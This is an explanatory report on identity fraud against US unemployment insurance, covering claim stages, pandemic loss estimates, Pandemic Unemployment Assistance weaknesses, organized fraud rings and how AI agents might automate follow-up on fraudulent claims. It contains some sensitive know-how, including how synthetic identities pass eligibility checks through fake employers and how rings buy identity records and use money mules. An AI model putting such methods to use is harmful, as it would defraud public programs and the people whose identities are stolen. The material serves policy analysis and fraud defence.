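# AI Agents and Identity Fraud Against Public Benefit Programs

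## What is identity fraud in benefit programs, and what would an AI agent change?

Identity fraud against a public benefit program means claiming public money in the name of another person, or of a person who does not exist. In the more familiar kind of benefit fraud, real claimants use their own names but lie about their income, work or household. Most of the public evidence on identity fraud comes from the United States, and much of it concerns unemployment insurance (UI), the joint federal and state program that pays part of lost wages to people who lose their jobs. Taxes on employers fund most of UI, and 53 agencies (in the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands) run it, each under its own law.

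The problem became national in 2020, when Congress responded to COVID-19 by creating Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), a temporary program for self-employed workers and others not covered by regular unemployment insurance. Organized groups used stolen identities to file claims on a large scale. An analysis by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, cites a federal estimate of $100 billion to $135 billion in fraud across all unemployment programs during the pandemic. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps on their own, could let far fewer people run such a scheme.

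### The five stages of a claim

Suppose a warehouse in Fresno lays off a packer, and she claims UI from California's Employment Development Department (EDD). The first step is the *application*, in which she logs in to an account on EDD's website, then fills out and submits a new claim. Next comes *identity proofing*, which establishes that she is the real person she says she is. According to California EDD's *Manage Your Benefits Online*, the website redirects her to ID.me, a private company whose software compares a photo or video of her face with her identity document. The *eligibility check* determines whether she qualifies. EDD compares the wages she reported with payroll data from employers, and her former employer can contradict her account of how the job ended. If something does not match, her claim may show as "Pending" while EDD mails her a request for information or arranges a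 phone interview, according to California EDD's *Unemployment Insurance*. The next step is *payment*. The first week is an unpaid waiting period, after which she certifies every two weeks that she still qualifies, and the money goes to a bank account or a prepaid card. The last step is *withdrawal*, when she spends the money or takes it out in cash.

In practice the stages overlap. EDD also confirms applicants' details with the Social Security Administration and the state's motor vehicle department, and staff used to handle much of this work. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on the budget, reported in 2022 that EDD sent about 40% of applications to staff for manual processing, often because of incomplete information or minor discrepancies. So a claim requires human labour from both the claimant and the agency.

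A thief can get a benefit paid but fail to withdraw the money. The Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General (DOL OIG) analysed 6.5 million prepaid unemployment cards. According to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), $720 million remained on unused cards, and another $192 million had passed to state unclaimed-property offices. The inspector general describes this money as potentially tied to pandemic fraud, though some of it may belong to genuine claimants who never used their cards.

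### Which stage each kind of fraud attacks

In stolen-identity fraud, a thief files a claim in a real person's name without that person's knowledge. The thief has the victim's name and Social Security number, but must still pass identity proofing, where the agency checks that the claimant is the person named. The claim may then pass the eligibility check easily, because the victim's wage record is real. The victim's employer is the more likely obstacle, since the agency may ask it about the layoff of someone who still works there.

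A synthetic identity is an invented person, usually built from some real data (such as a Social Security number) and some false data. It has to pass identity proofing too, but in regular UI the eligibility check is also an obstacle, because an invented worker has no wages on file. A fraudster can get around this by registering a business that exists only on paper and then "laying off" its staff. The Niskanen Center reports that Colorado alone registered more than 7,000 fake employers during the pandemic. PUA was easier to exploit because much of the eligibility check didn't apply to self-employed applicants. The Legislative Analyst's Office pointed out that they had no payroll record for EDD to compare and no former employer to object.

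Fake claimant identities and fictitious employers are both still common. *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity* (Evermore and Parker, 2026) surveyed state UI agencies early in 2026, and the 34 that gave valid responses reported these two types of fraud most often.

Account takeover exploits a genuine claim. After the packer has passed every check, someone obtains her login, for instance through a phishing message, and redirects her payments. Because the fraud happens at the payment stage, it bypasses most of the earlier stages. Several states told Evermore and Parker that attempts to redirect payments after approval had increased. The immediate victim is the genuine claimant, who misses a payment she was counting on.

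Eligibility fraud doesn't require a false identity. The packer finds a new job in March but keeps certifying until May. Her face matches her driver's license, so even better identity proofing would not catch her. The agency can catch her only by repeating the eligibility check while she is collecting benefits. She can also spend the money from her own account, whereas anyone who claims under another name has to get the money out without leaving a trail. Thieves often do that through a money mule, a person or account that receives stolen funds and passes them on.

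Federal guidance uses broader categories for these cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance Fraud* (2023) takes only two types from that guidance, eligibility fraud and identity fraud, and defines identity fraud as the use of another person's identifying information. An invented claimant does not fit that definition well, and figures based on it do not separate stolen identities from synthetic ones.

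### Improper payments and fraud

Improper payments made up 13.14% of UI benefit spending in fiscal year 2025, or about $4.95 billion out of $37.7 billion, according to the Department of Labor's *improper payments historical information*. This is the most recent official rate. It counts any payment that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, including underpayments, whether through fraud or error, so it is not a fraud rate. The department says most improper payments in UI come from mistakes by agencies and claimants, and from employers who reply late or not at all, rather than from fraud.

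Intent separates fraud from error. The state overpays the packer by the same amount whether she misunderstands how to report a weekend shift or hides it, but only hiding it is fraud. Each state's law defines UI fraud for itself, though the definitions generally require a knowing and willful act.

The rate comes from a survey called Benefit Accuracy Measurement. As the Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity* describes it, the states together draw about 24,000 cases a year, between 360 and 480 in each state, and investigate them. The causes they find are mostly mundane. In the Department of Labor's *Leading Causes of UI Overpayments*, the breakdown of overpaid dollars for 2025 runs as follows:

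| Cause of overpayment | Share of overpaid dollars, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Claimant did not actively look for work | 36.6% |
| Claimant kept claiming after returning to work, or misreported earnings | 29.4% |
| Claimant had quit, or the employer had fired them for cause | 15.7% |
| Claimant was not able to work or not available for work | 5.1% |
| Other eligibility issues, including false identity | 3.1% |

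The last category includes false identity along with refusals of work, self-employment, immigration status and other issues. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* puts total overpayments for the same period at $4.55 billion, so that category totals roughly $140 million. Identity fraud in regular UI payments cannot have exceeded that amount, provided that the investigators recognized it.

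Even the overpayments that states classify as fraud are mostly eligibility fraud. In the 2023 data reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Separation issues (unemployment insurance)*, unreported or misreported earnings made up 57% of fraudulent overpayments, and misreported reasons for leaving a job made up another 24%.

The rate's history supports the same conclusion. The rate was 13.05% in 2018, before the pandemic schemes, and almost exactly the same in 2025. The category that includes false identity changed much more, rising from 2.9% of overpaid dollars in 2020 to 15.9% in 2021 before falling again. A wave of identity fraud would produce this pattern, but the category also includes other kinds of overpayment, so the pattern doesn't prove there was one.

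*Improper Payments*, published in April 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, gives higher figures for the same year, 14.9% and $5.6 billion. They are higher because they include "unknown" payments, which had too little documentation to tell whether they were proper. Some of those could be fraud, but there is no way to know how many from the label alone.

A more serious limitation is that the survey samples only payments, so it misses fraudulent claims that the agency stops. Many states told Evermore and Parker that they now flag most suspected fraudulent claims before paying. Most of those states blamed bad actors for the majority of fraud but reported that only a small portion of overpayments went to them. Identity fraud can therefore make up a small share of paid dollars even when a program is under constant attack. The survey also misses legitimate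 claimants who never get paid. If the packer fails the face comparison and gives up, she receives no payment for the survey to sample. It also excludes temporary programs such as PUA.

### Scripts, chatbots and agents

People use "AI fraud" and "bots" loosely, and the evidence is hard to read without separating three arrangements.

A *script* is a program that repeats a fixed sequence of steps, such as opening a form, entering the next name on a list, and submitting it. Scripts don't need AI, and they already produce fraud attempts in enormous volume. Maryland saw half a million fraud attempts between May and June 2021, which the Niskanen Center attributes to botnet accounts (accounts under automated control) that applied for UI in bulk. But a script can handle only what its programmer foresaw. If a claim's status changes to "Pending" and EDD asks for an explanation of a gap in the wage record,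 a simple form-filling script can't provide one.

A *person using a chatbot* can answer that request by pasting in the question and sending the plausible reply the chatbot drafts. The chatbot makes the work faster and the writing better, but the person still has to notice the request, decide what to do about it and send the answer, which limits how many claims one person can manage.

An *AI agent* takes over that middle part. It is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser, email or payment services. Given the goal of getting a claim paid, an agent could in principle submit the form, check the account for messages, respond to a request for information and certify two weeks later, with no person choosing each step. (Nothing about this is inherently criminal. The packer might want an agent to do the same for her own claim, which would complicate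 any defence that treats automation itself as a sign of fraud.)

Real schemes will mix scripts, AI assistants and agents. A script may call a language model to fill in a single field, and a person may supervise twenty agents. A workable test is what happens when the agency does something unexpected. A script stops, an assistant needs a person to decide what to do, and an agent works out a response and carries on.

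Much of the present evidence is too vague to pass or fail that test. The agencies in Evermore and Parker's survey described automated claim submission, bot activity against claimant portals and "usage of artificial intelligence" as emerging tactics. The survey's early findings do not break down the AI use further, so it could include anything from a chatbot-written letter to a working agent.

Predictions have the same ambiguity. The Niskanen Center argues that AI will probably be used in unemployment fraud mostly to automate existing, ordinary schemes, such as filling in claim forms under stolen identities or writing a fake business's paperwork. It adds that even low-quality claims could overwhelm an unprepared office and delay everyone else's. That is plausible, but a script connected to a text generator could do this without an agent. An agent would add a new capability after the application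 is filed, by handling the slow exchange of requests and replies with the office.

AI would hardly affect some of the problem. The Niskanen Center expects little change in claimants' failure to report a new job, since leaving out information doesn't require software. The same is presumably true of failing to look for work. Those two categories in the table account for about two thirds of overpaid dollars.

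### Two questions

How much agents matter for identity fraud depends first on which human labour limited past schemes and whether agents can replace it. If the limit was filling in forms, agents add little, because scripts had already automated that by 2021. If it was getting each claim through identity proofing and follow-up requests, agents could add a great deal. If it was withdrawing the money, which involves physical cards and money mules, a fraudster with a thousand approved claims might still lack enough people to collect the payments.

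The other question is whether the harm that the defences do to genuine claimants outweighs the money they save. California's Legislative Analyst's Office considers it infeasible to eliminate all fraud, and warns that trying would require onerous standards and a long application process. In 2020 a team that the governor had appointed to examine EDD's backlog found that staff uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged for closer review, and the other 499 applicants had to wait too. But a check can also spare people that wait. The Legislative Analyst's Office credited automated identity verification with letting EDD process more claims without manual review. The harm is hard to weigh against the savings because it consists largely of weeks without income. If fraud became cheaper to commit, that would also push agencies toward stricter checks on everyone.

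## How much did pandemic unemployment fraud cost, and how is that known?

The most careful estimate of pandemic unemployment fraud, published by GAO in September 2023, is $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of the roughly $900 billion that states paid out. Other figures range from about $5 billion to more than $400 billion, largely because they measure different things.

| Figure | Produced by | What it counts |
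|---|---|---|
| $5.3 billion | States, May 2023 | Overpayments that states had formally classified as fraud |
| $45.6 billion | DOL OIG, September 2022 | Payments with at least one of four warning signs |
| Over $60 billion | GAO, December 2022 | Low-end fraud rate from regular UI, applied to all programs |
| Over $76 billion | DOL OIG, February 2023 | Central fraud rate from regular UI, applied to all programs |
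| $100 billion to $135 billion | GAO, September 2023 | Estimated fraud in all programs, using a sample of PUA payments |
| $191 billion | DOL OIG, February 2023 | Improper payments, whether from fraud or error |
| Over $400 billion | ID.me's chief executive, June 2021 | Unclear, because the company supplied no method |

### Counts and extrapolations

By May 2023, states had identified $55.8 billion in overpayments since the start of the pandemic and classified $5.3 billion of that as fraud. A claim enters the fraud total only after a state has investigated it and formally found fraud, so a state with few investigators will report little fraud even if it lost a lot. The reported figures are also inconsistent. In 2021, California alone reported $11 billion in confirmed losses, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which is about twice the $5.3 billion in fraud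 for all states in the 2023 data.

DOL OIG's $45.6 billion is the total paid on claims that showed at least one of four warning signs of fraud: a Social Security number used in several states, a dead person's number, a federal prisoner's number, or a suspicious email account. GAO explained in December 2022 that this total could be too high or too low. Some flagged claims are genuine, and the search misses a thief who uses a living person's number once, in one state, with an ordinary email address.

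To estimate fraud beyond the cases investigators could count, GAO used Benefit Accuracy Measurement, the survey behind the official improper payment rate. The survey showed a fraud rate of 8.6% in regular UI between July 2020 and June 2021. GAO applied the lower end of the margin of error, 7.6%, to all UI spending during the pandemic, about $878 billion. This gives $67 billion, which GAO rounded down to "over $60 billion". *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud in Context* (Weidinger and Simon, 2024) reports that the inspector general used the central rate instead and projected over $76 billion. Both estimates rest on the same survey result, so they don't independently confirm each other.

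They also share the survey's gaps. The survey stopped for three months at the start of the pandemic and never covered PUA, so GAO treated its $60 billion estimate as a lower limit.

The $191 billion figure comes from applying the survey's 21.52% improper payment rate in the same way. People often mistake it for a fraud total. A House subcommittee's final report in December 2024 described the whole amount as fraudulent payments, according to Route Fifty's *States were not prepared to face COVID-era UI fraud, congressional report says* (2024). The inspector general had attributed only $76 billion of it, about 40%, to fraud.

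### How GAO reached $100 billion to $135 billion

The 2023 estimate was higher mainly because it included PUA. GAO started from payments that the Department of Labor had already selected for its own review of the program. GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*, published in 2024, describes the sampling, which went roughly as follows:

1. The department drew a sample of 2,540 PUA payments. DOL OIG searched them for signs of fraud, such as an email address that also appeared on more than 2,000 other payments.
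2. GAO selected 260 of these payments for closer review. It compared its sample with Social Security's death records and with a national directory of newly hired workers, which can show wages that a claimant did not report.
3. Where something matched, analysts read the state's case file, looked at public information and discussed the case with DOL OIG. They also checked claimants' personal details against Social Security records.
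4. Unless the beneficiary was dead, GAO treated a payment as fraudulent only if it had more than one indicator of fraud.
5. GAO extrapolated from the sample to a national estimate, with a 95% confidence interval to allow for the sample's size and design.

The sample lacked some of the data GAO needed, so GAO also estimated missing values from related data, a method called imputation. To do this, it drew on several data sources and built an econometric model of claims and economic conditions.

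GAO did not publish a separate fraud rate for PUA. Weidinger and Simon inferred a rate of roughly 15% to 26%, based on the change in the overall rate from about 9% to between 11% and 15%. The arithmetic works if about a third of the money went through PUA. The wide range is not surprising, because if a fifth of PUA payments were fraudulent, a simple random sample of 260 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points in either direction. GAO's design may have been more complicated, but any sample that small would give an imprecise estimate.

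The Department of Labor objected to the estimate before GAO published it. In an August 2023 letter, it wrote that GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud", according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). The department argued that GAO had relied too heavily on a small sample and had measured "fraud risk" rather than actual fraud. According to The Washington Times (2023), GAO replied that it had required multiple indicators and reviewed payments by hand at several levels, so if anything it had missed some fraud.

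The complaint about sample size justifies a wide range, but it isn't a reason to lower it. The complaint about "fraud risk" is stronger, because an indicator is not proof. Colorado's labor department checked the claims that the state auditor had flagged as likely or potentially fraudulent and found that investigations had already cleared some of them. GAO's review of case files should have removed some errors of this kind, though probably not all. The estimate could also have missed fraud, since a thief whose stolen identity passed every check might leave no indicator. In Federal News Network's *This line of federal improper spending is among the most galling*, Seto Bagdoyan, who directs forensic audits at GAO, said the estimate was likely too low because GAO lacked a full picture of fraudulent cases to sample from.

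More importantly, the range covers eligibility fraud as well as identity fraud. A match in the directory of new hires could mean that a thief had used the name of someone who was still working, or that a real claimant had gone back to work and kept collecting benefits. GAO's total of $100 billion to $135 billion doesn't separate the two kinds of fraud, so identity fraud alone must have cost less, by an unknown amount.

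### Where the $400 billion figure came from

In June 2021 Blake Hall, the chief executive of ID.me, asserted that the country had lost more than $400 billion to fraudulent unemployment claims, perhaps half of all the money paid. Axios reported the figure and noted a week later that the government had not officially audited the issue. Hall had predicted losses of more than $200 billion that March on the Identity Theft Resource Center's *the Fraudian Slip Podcast*.

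Two House committees later asked ID.me how it had arrived at the number. The company did not provide a method and instead cited public statements, outside analysts and its own observations, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis in *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022). The estimates ID.me named, which included $20 billion for California and about $8.5 billion for Michigan, all came out after Hall's claim. Only a Heritage Foundation estimate of $357 billion was close to $400 billion, and it had used ID.me's figure as a source.

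The committees' chairs accused ID.me of making the claim to increase demand for its product. At least 25 state agencies had hired the company, for nearly $45 million in total. The Tax Adviser reported that Hall denied this motive. According to Insurance Journal (2022), the company said it was premature to call the figure baseless while government audits continued.

ID.me still stood by the number in 2024. Taylor (2024), in *Taylor Testimony*, told Congress on the company's behalf that the number was based on what ID.me had seen across 27 states, along with the opinions of analysts and law enforcement. The company's identity checks do give it useful information about attempted fraud, but turning that into a dollar figure requires knowing how much money states then paid to impostors.

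The later evidence also makes $400 billion, about 46% of all unemployment spending, very hard to believe. In August 2023 the Department of Labor published its review of the 2,540 PUA payments, which Weidinger and Simon break down. The review found that 17.0% of benefits were overpayments, and the department could not tell whether another 17.4% were valid. (Adding underpayments gives the widely quoted improper payment rate of 35.9%.) Even if every overpayment and every undetermined payment were fraud, PUA's fraud rate would be about 34%. For total fraud to reach $400 billion, the other programs would need a higher rate than PUA, the program that thieves hit hardest.

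People have nonetheless kept citing the $400 billion figure. When GAO published its estimate in September 2023, the House Ways and Means Committee cited both figures in a press release and attributed the $400 billion to "outside experts".

### Recoveries and prosecutions

States had recovered $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments by May 2023. By October, according to Weidinger and Simon, that had risen to $1.3 billion, out of $7.2 billion in recovered overpayments of all kinds. The $1.3 billion is about a quarter of the fraud that states had identified, but only around 1% of what GAO estimates they lost. Bagdoyan gave lower recovery rates, 6% for fraudulent payments overall and 4% for PUA, which don't match the published state totals. Weidinger and Simon calculate from Congressional Budget Office projections that states will eventually recover at most 8% of identified fraud losses.

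Part of the reason is that the usual recovery methods work only when claimants use their own identities. If the packer in Fresno keeps collecting benefits after she finds a job, the state can deduct what she owes from her tax refund or a later unemployment claim. If a thief collected in her name, those methods would take the money from her.

Prosecutions have reached a similarly small share. GAO told Congress in February 2023 that DOL OIG had opened more than 198,000 complaints and investigations involving UI between April 2020 and January 2023, and that its investigations had produced more than 1,200 indictments or initial charges. By GAO's count, at least 380 people had pleaded guilty to federal charges by then, and three had been convicted at trial. DOL OIG valued seizures, court-ordered repayments and similar results at $905 million, though defendants do not always pay what courts order.

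The Justice Department's later totals are larger but cover all pandemic relief programs. By August 2023 it had charged more than 3,000 people and seized more than $1.4 billion, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Under the law as of 2022, prosecutors had five years to charge the original frauds as ordinary mail or wire fraud, or ten if the scheme affected a financial institution.

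### Why PUA was hit hardest

In regular UI, staff review an application and can question the claimant and the employer before paying. PUA skipped this step for its first nine months. Applicants certified their own work history and eligibility, and the state then approved and paid the claim. The CARES Act, the March 2020 law that created the program, required states to accept this self-certification and did not require proof of past income. In one claim that GAO reviewed, the applicant said COVID-19 had forced them to stop a lawn service business in early February 2020, when their state had no reported cases and no restrictions. The state paid the claim for 28 weeks, and GAO found no sign that it had checked the applicant's account.

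State agencies had no payroll records or former employer to check a claim against, and they generally could not see the tax records that would have confirmed self-employment income, as Weidinger and Simon point out. Stolen personal details and a ticked box for a COVID-related reason were usually enough to get benefits.

Backdating made each successful claim much more valuable. Eligibility went back to January 27, 2020, so a person who applied in early May could claim about 14 weeks of benefits at once. At the typical minimum benefit of $160 a week, that comes to $2,240. Five weeks of the $600 weekly supplement that Congress added from the end of March bring the total to $5,240. Weidinger and Simon likewise put the first payment on such a claim at over $5,000. Before the pandemic, a fraudster had to obtain wage information and be ready to answer on the employer's behalf to collect a few hundred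 dollars a week.

The lump sum also weakened any check that came after payment. GAO describes a claim that a state rejected about a month after filing because the claimant had not completed identity verification. By then, the state had paid more than $9,000 because the claim was backdated.

States slowly added checks as the losses became obvious. In GAO's survey, 35% of responding states verified government-issued identification for PUA in April 2020, and 77% did by December. The share using outside identity verification companies rose from 19% to a peak of 79%. Some states applied the new checks only to new claims. One claimant applied in July 2020, a month before their state introduced identity verification, and never had to go through it. They collected benefits for 65 weeks despite several signs of fraud on the claim.

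In December 2020, Congress added requirements that applicants document their past work and that states have procedures for verifying identity. But documents helped only if someone examined them properly. GAO found that one state had accepted a wage statement with mismatched fonts and a Social Security number that wasn't the applicant's.

This was partly foreseeable. In April 2020 the inspector general warned about the older disaster program on which Congress had modelled PUA. In one state, more than 71% of sampled recipients in that program had received improper payments.

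The pandemic losses are also weak evidence about what would happen if AI agents targeted a program whose staff ask applicants follow-up questions. Early PUA applicants were asked hardly any, so an agent would have had little advantage over a script. The losses show how much thieves could take with stolen data and a simple form.

### California and the end of automatic backdating

Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) accounted for 94% of suspected unemployment fraud in California. The state's Employment Development Department suspected $18.7 billion of fraud in PUA and $1.3 billion in state unemployment benefits, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office.

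The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks even the $1.3 billion is probably far too high. EDD counted a state claim as fraudulent if the claimant did not respond to its request for more proof of identity. Many of these people had already used up their benefits and had little reason to respond. Others may have given up after trying to send documents. An alternative estimate, based on how rarely EDD staff found fraud in the claims they reviewed, is a loss of $100 million out of $35 billion in state benefits. If EDD classified PUA claims in the same way, the $18.7 billion could also include some payments to genuine claimants.

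In Arizona, Georgia, Hawaii, Nevada and Rhode Island, people submitted more UI claims in 2020 than there were workers. Some of the excess could be innocent, since a person who lost two jobs or first applied to the wrong program might file more than once. States also did not pay all of these claims. But repeat filing by honest workers is unlikely to explain totals this high, especially in the new PUA program. In California, PUA cases rose from 3.1 million to almost 7.0 million within two weeks in August 2020, with no similar spike in applications for regular benefits.

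EDD investigated the surge and stopped automatically backdating PUA claims in September 2020. The Department of Labor soon advised other states to take a similar step. Fraudulent PUA claims in California then fell sharply, which suggests that the lump sum was a large part of the attraction.

The effect of ending automatic backdating is hard to estimate because EDD made several other changes at about the same time. It stopped allowing multiple claims from one address, closed new applications for two weeks and began setting up ID.me's identity check. The evidence for the fall is also a chart of weekly applications, which mixes genuine and fraudulent ones. Still, whatever the size of the effect, ending automatic backdating reduces what a thief can collect before anyone notices, and the agency doesn't have to tell thieves from genuine claimants to do it. But honest applicants who filed late had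 to wait longer for the weeks of benefits they were owed.

### The claimants over 115 years old

In April 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's federal cost-cutting group, announced that it had found unemployment claims since 2020 from people of impossible ages. It listed 24,500 claimants over 115 years old, who had claimed $59 million, and 28,000 between the ages of one and five, who had claimed $254 million. Another 9,700, with birth dates more than 15 years in the future, had claimed $69 million. The Department of Labor confirmed the findings, according to Fox Business' *DOGE finds thousands of fake unemployment claims*.

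Former Labor Department officials said DOGE had misread the data, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Overhypes Unemployment Audit Result, Ex-Labor Officials Say* (2025). Evermore explained in *Evermore Statement on Doge Tweets* (2025) that the department had encouraged states to create "pseudo-identities" when they identified probable identity theft.

Suppose a thief had claimed benefits in the packer's name in 2020. If EDD left the claim attached to her, it could interfere when she later needed benefits herself. If EDD deleted the claim, it would lose its record of the fraud. EDD can avoid both problems by keeping the claim but replacing identifying details, such as the date of birth, with placeholders. Anyone who later searches the database may then find what looks like a payment to a 120-year-old, when the money went to a thief who used a living person's name.

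The same confusion had come up earlier, when the inspector general counted 4,895 claims from people over 100 between March 2020 and April 2022. The department replied in a memo that many of these were "pseudo records" of fraud that states had already identified, according to Fortune (2025).

So the payments were probably fraudulent in many cases, but the ages were false and the discovery was not new. Placeholders may not explain every record. DOGE counted five times as many people over 115 as the inspector general had counted over 100. States may have kept adding placeholders as they cleaned up old cases, or some records may have another cause, such as typing errors or failed checks. In September 2023 the inspector general recommended new controls on claims from people under 14 or over 100. The department did not accept all of the recommendations, citing cost, feasibility and limits on its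 legal authority to obtain data. All the claims on DOGE's list total $382 million, less than half a percent of even GAO's low-end estimate.

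## How did organized groups turn stolen and invented identities into payments?

Organized groups split the work among specialists. Some sold identity records, while others prepared applications, supplied bank accounts, passed the money on or converted it into cash. Maimon (2026), a criminologist at Georgia State University, described this division of labour to a House subcommittee in July 2026. Maimon's team collects posts from the online markets where these specialists trade, so the testimony rests on direct observation. But Maimon also heads fraud research at SentiLink and testified on its behalf. SentiLink sells identity verification to banks and government agencies, so it stands to gain if Congress takes the threat seriously.

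The team counted about 340 posts about unemployment fraud on the messaging app Telegram in one week of August 2020, and more than 12,000 in one week of October. The posts offered tutorials or services, or showed off successful claims. These counts measure advertising rather than fraud, since a seller can post the same worthless offer many times. Washington State had already lost more than half a billion dollars in May, so organized groups did not need a busy public market to start. The market more likely helped other people copy them.

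### What each specialist cost

Identity records were cheap, and years of data breaches had made them plentiful. Maimon puts the current price of a complete package at a few dollars. In 2021 a seller on a dark web forum asked $70 for a profile tailored to a particular state, with no guarantee of success, according to ProPublica's *How Unemployment Insurance Fraud Exploded During the Pandemic*. Thieves could also use the same record repeatedly. Someone filed claims under a single Social Security number in 40 states, and 29 of those states paid a total of $222,532.

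Preparers had to know what each state's application required and which answers would raise suspicion. They could also buy that knowledge, and one seller advertised a guide to Michigan's system for $200. A guide lost its value once the state changed its checks, but sellers quickly offered a new one. Carlos Asuncion of the cybersecurity firm F5 told ProPublica that patterns in the applications suggested they were typed by hired workers in China, Brazil, Mexico and West Africa, among other places. This labor cost very little, and ads for it often appear on websites where people earn pennies per task.

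Finding people who could deal with the agency after filing was probably harder. In CBS News' *Massachusetts Seeing 'Tremendous Amount' Of Unemployment Fraud*, Charlie Baker, then governor of Massachusetts, said fraudsters were paying people to phone unemployment offices and pose as claimants, but he didn't say how much. A caller can handle only one conversation at a time and has to answer questions convincingly, so this work would be harder to scale than typing. An AI agent might be able to take it over.

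The next specialist supplied an account that could receive the money. Some groups opened accounts in the victims' names, so the names on the payment and the account matched. Others used money mules, who forwarded the payments for a fee. ProPublica does not give the fee, and Maimon does not give a price for accounts or for "cash-out" services, which convert the proceeds into something the group can spend. These prices would be useful to know because a bank can freeze an account or return a payment even after every earlier step has succeeded.

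### Washington State, May 2020

In late April 2020, a federal agency told a fraud investigator at Washington's Employment Security Department that someone had filed claims in the names of Seattle city employees who still had their jobs. The department had assigned the investigator to answer phones, so a colleague took the case. According to *Washington's Unemployment Benefit Programs in 2020* (Washington State Auditor's Office, 2021), managers took several weeks to understand the size of the problem. On May 14, the Secret Service issued an alert, and the department suspended payments for two days.

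The department identified $647 million in fraudulent payments for 2020. More than $570 million of that went out in two weeks of May on more than 100,000 claims, or roughly $5,700 per claim, which is close to the first payment on a backdated PUA claim. The thieves had chosen victims who worked in industries with few layoffs and had probably never applied for benefits. They had also hired people to type in the applications instead of filling them in automatically. The auditors concluded that the department's tools at the time could not have caught claims like these, even if the state had kept its usual unpaid waiting week.

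The true loss was probably higher, because the department did not run its improved fraud checks on earlier claims. ProPublica reported that state auditors had counted $1.1 billion in possible impostor fraud across nearly 250,000 claims by the summer of 2021.

Getting a claim approved and paid did not guarantee that thieves kept the money. By March 2021 the department had recovered $370 million, or 57% of the fraud it had identified. Most of this came from banks that returned payments, for example because the name on a payment did not match the account. Banks had also frozen other suspicious transactions, but some hesitated to return that money in case the claims were genuine.

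This is good evidence that withdrawal was a bottleneck, at least in Washington, but it may not generalize. The $370 million equals more than a quarter of the $1.3 billion in fraudulent payments that all states had recovered by October 2023. Washington also noticed the fraud within weeks, when banks could probably still reach more of the money. A state that noticed six months later would have had much less left to recover.

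### Scattered Canary and two court cases

News reports blamed much of the Washington fraud on Scattered Canary, a Nigerian group that the email security company Agari had tracked for years. Agari found that the group had filed at least 174 claims in Washington since April 29, and at least 17 in Massachusetts over two days in May. The group used 259 variations of one email address that all delivered to the same inbox, so it could handle correspondence about many claims without monitoring many accounts. Agari also identified 47 prepaid card accounts that received the payments, each in a victim's name.

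Agari estimated that the Washington claims could have cost up to $4.7 million if the state had paid them for the maximum period. But 174 claims is less than 0.2% of the more than 100,000 fraudulent claims the state paid in those two weeks. Agari may have seen only part of the group's activity, but the gap is large enough that many other people must have been involved. The state auditors thought it likely that other organized groups had taken part.

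Two federal cases give a better idea of what individual operators earned. Abidemi Rufai, an aide to a Nigerian state governor, used the stolen details of more than 20,000 Americans, according to the Justice Department's *Nigerian state official sentenced to 5 years in prison*. Fatiu Lawal and Sakiru Ambali, two Nigerians living in Canada, filed claims in more than 25 states. The Justice Department's *Nigerian who defrauded U.S. pandemic aid programs of more than $1 million* reports that Lawal had more than 14,000 stolen identities. The table compares the amounts they claimed with the amounts they received.

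| Defendant | Program | Filings | Amount sought | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rufai | Unemployment benefits, Washington only | Over 100 | Not stated | $350,763 |
| Rufai | Tax refunds, 2017 to 2020 | 675 | Over $1.7 million | $90,877 |
| Rufai | Hurricane relief, 2017 | 49 | $24,500 | $6,500 |
| Rufai | Disaster loans, 2020 | 19 | Not stated | $10,000 |
| Lawal and Ambali | Mainly unemployment benefits | Over 1,700 | About $25 million | About $2.7 million |
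| Lawal | Tax refunds, 2018 to 2022 | 3,000 | $7.5 million | $30,000 |
| Lawal and Ambali | Disaster loans | 38 | Not stated | $2,500 |

Neither operation ran short of identities. Lawal and Ambali's listed filings total about 4,700, a third of the number of identities in Lawal's collection. The defendants' earnings depended much more on the program than on the supply of identities. Lawal and Ambali received about 11% of the money they sought from unemployment claims, while Lawal received 0.4% of the tax refunds he sought. Investigators caught these defendants, so more careful thieves may have done better.

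Lawal set up four internet domains and created about 800 email addresses for the scheme. Agencies can search for patterns like this, but a match is weak proof of fraud. The Department of Labor OIG's *COVID-19* (2025) describes an audit of 168 claimants in ten states whom the inspector general had flagged for suspicious email accounts. The states had paid them $591,045 and confirmed only 14% of that as fraud. Some of the rest may also have been fraudulent, since the auditors found that states did not always have the staff or computer systems to confirm fraud. But an agency that cut off everyone with a suspicious email account would probably cut off some genuine claimants too.

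### How much of the filing was automated?

Some groups used scripts. ProPublica describes a bot that repeatedly completed New York's entire application process, but its account is based on one unnamed source. Baker blamed a "tremendous amount of bot-based fraud" after Massachusetts received 31,000 claims in one week and only 1,000 passed a screening. But claims filed by people can also fail a screening, so these numbers don't show how many were automated.

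The largest numbers come from Kansas, but they count fraudulent login attempts and bot attacks, and one thief could generate thousands of these without filing a claim. The state's labor department introduced a new identity system in February 2021 and announced that it had blocked more than one million of them within a week. The Kansas Governor's Office later put the total at 4.8 million, in a state with about three million residents. An award submission published by NASCIO (2021), the association of state chief information officers, defines a fraudulent login as an attempt to get into the system to file a false claim, and a bot attack as automated traffic meant to interfere with a website or its users.

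There is fairly good evidence that people typed many of the applications by hand. The Washington auditors and F5 both describe hired typists. One guide on sale for New York told buyers to type in the details themselves to avoid raising suspicion. Asuncion said human labour could even be cheaper than writing and updating a program. Scattered Canary's known claims in Washington averaged roughly nine a day, which one person could file without automation.

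No one has published a figure for the share of claims that scripts filed. The evidence suggests that automation produced much of the traffic, but hand typing was common in the schemes that got paid. Typing probably did not hold those schemes back, because typists cost so little. An AI agent that only replaced them would save a group very little money.

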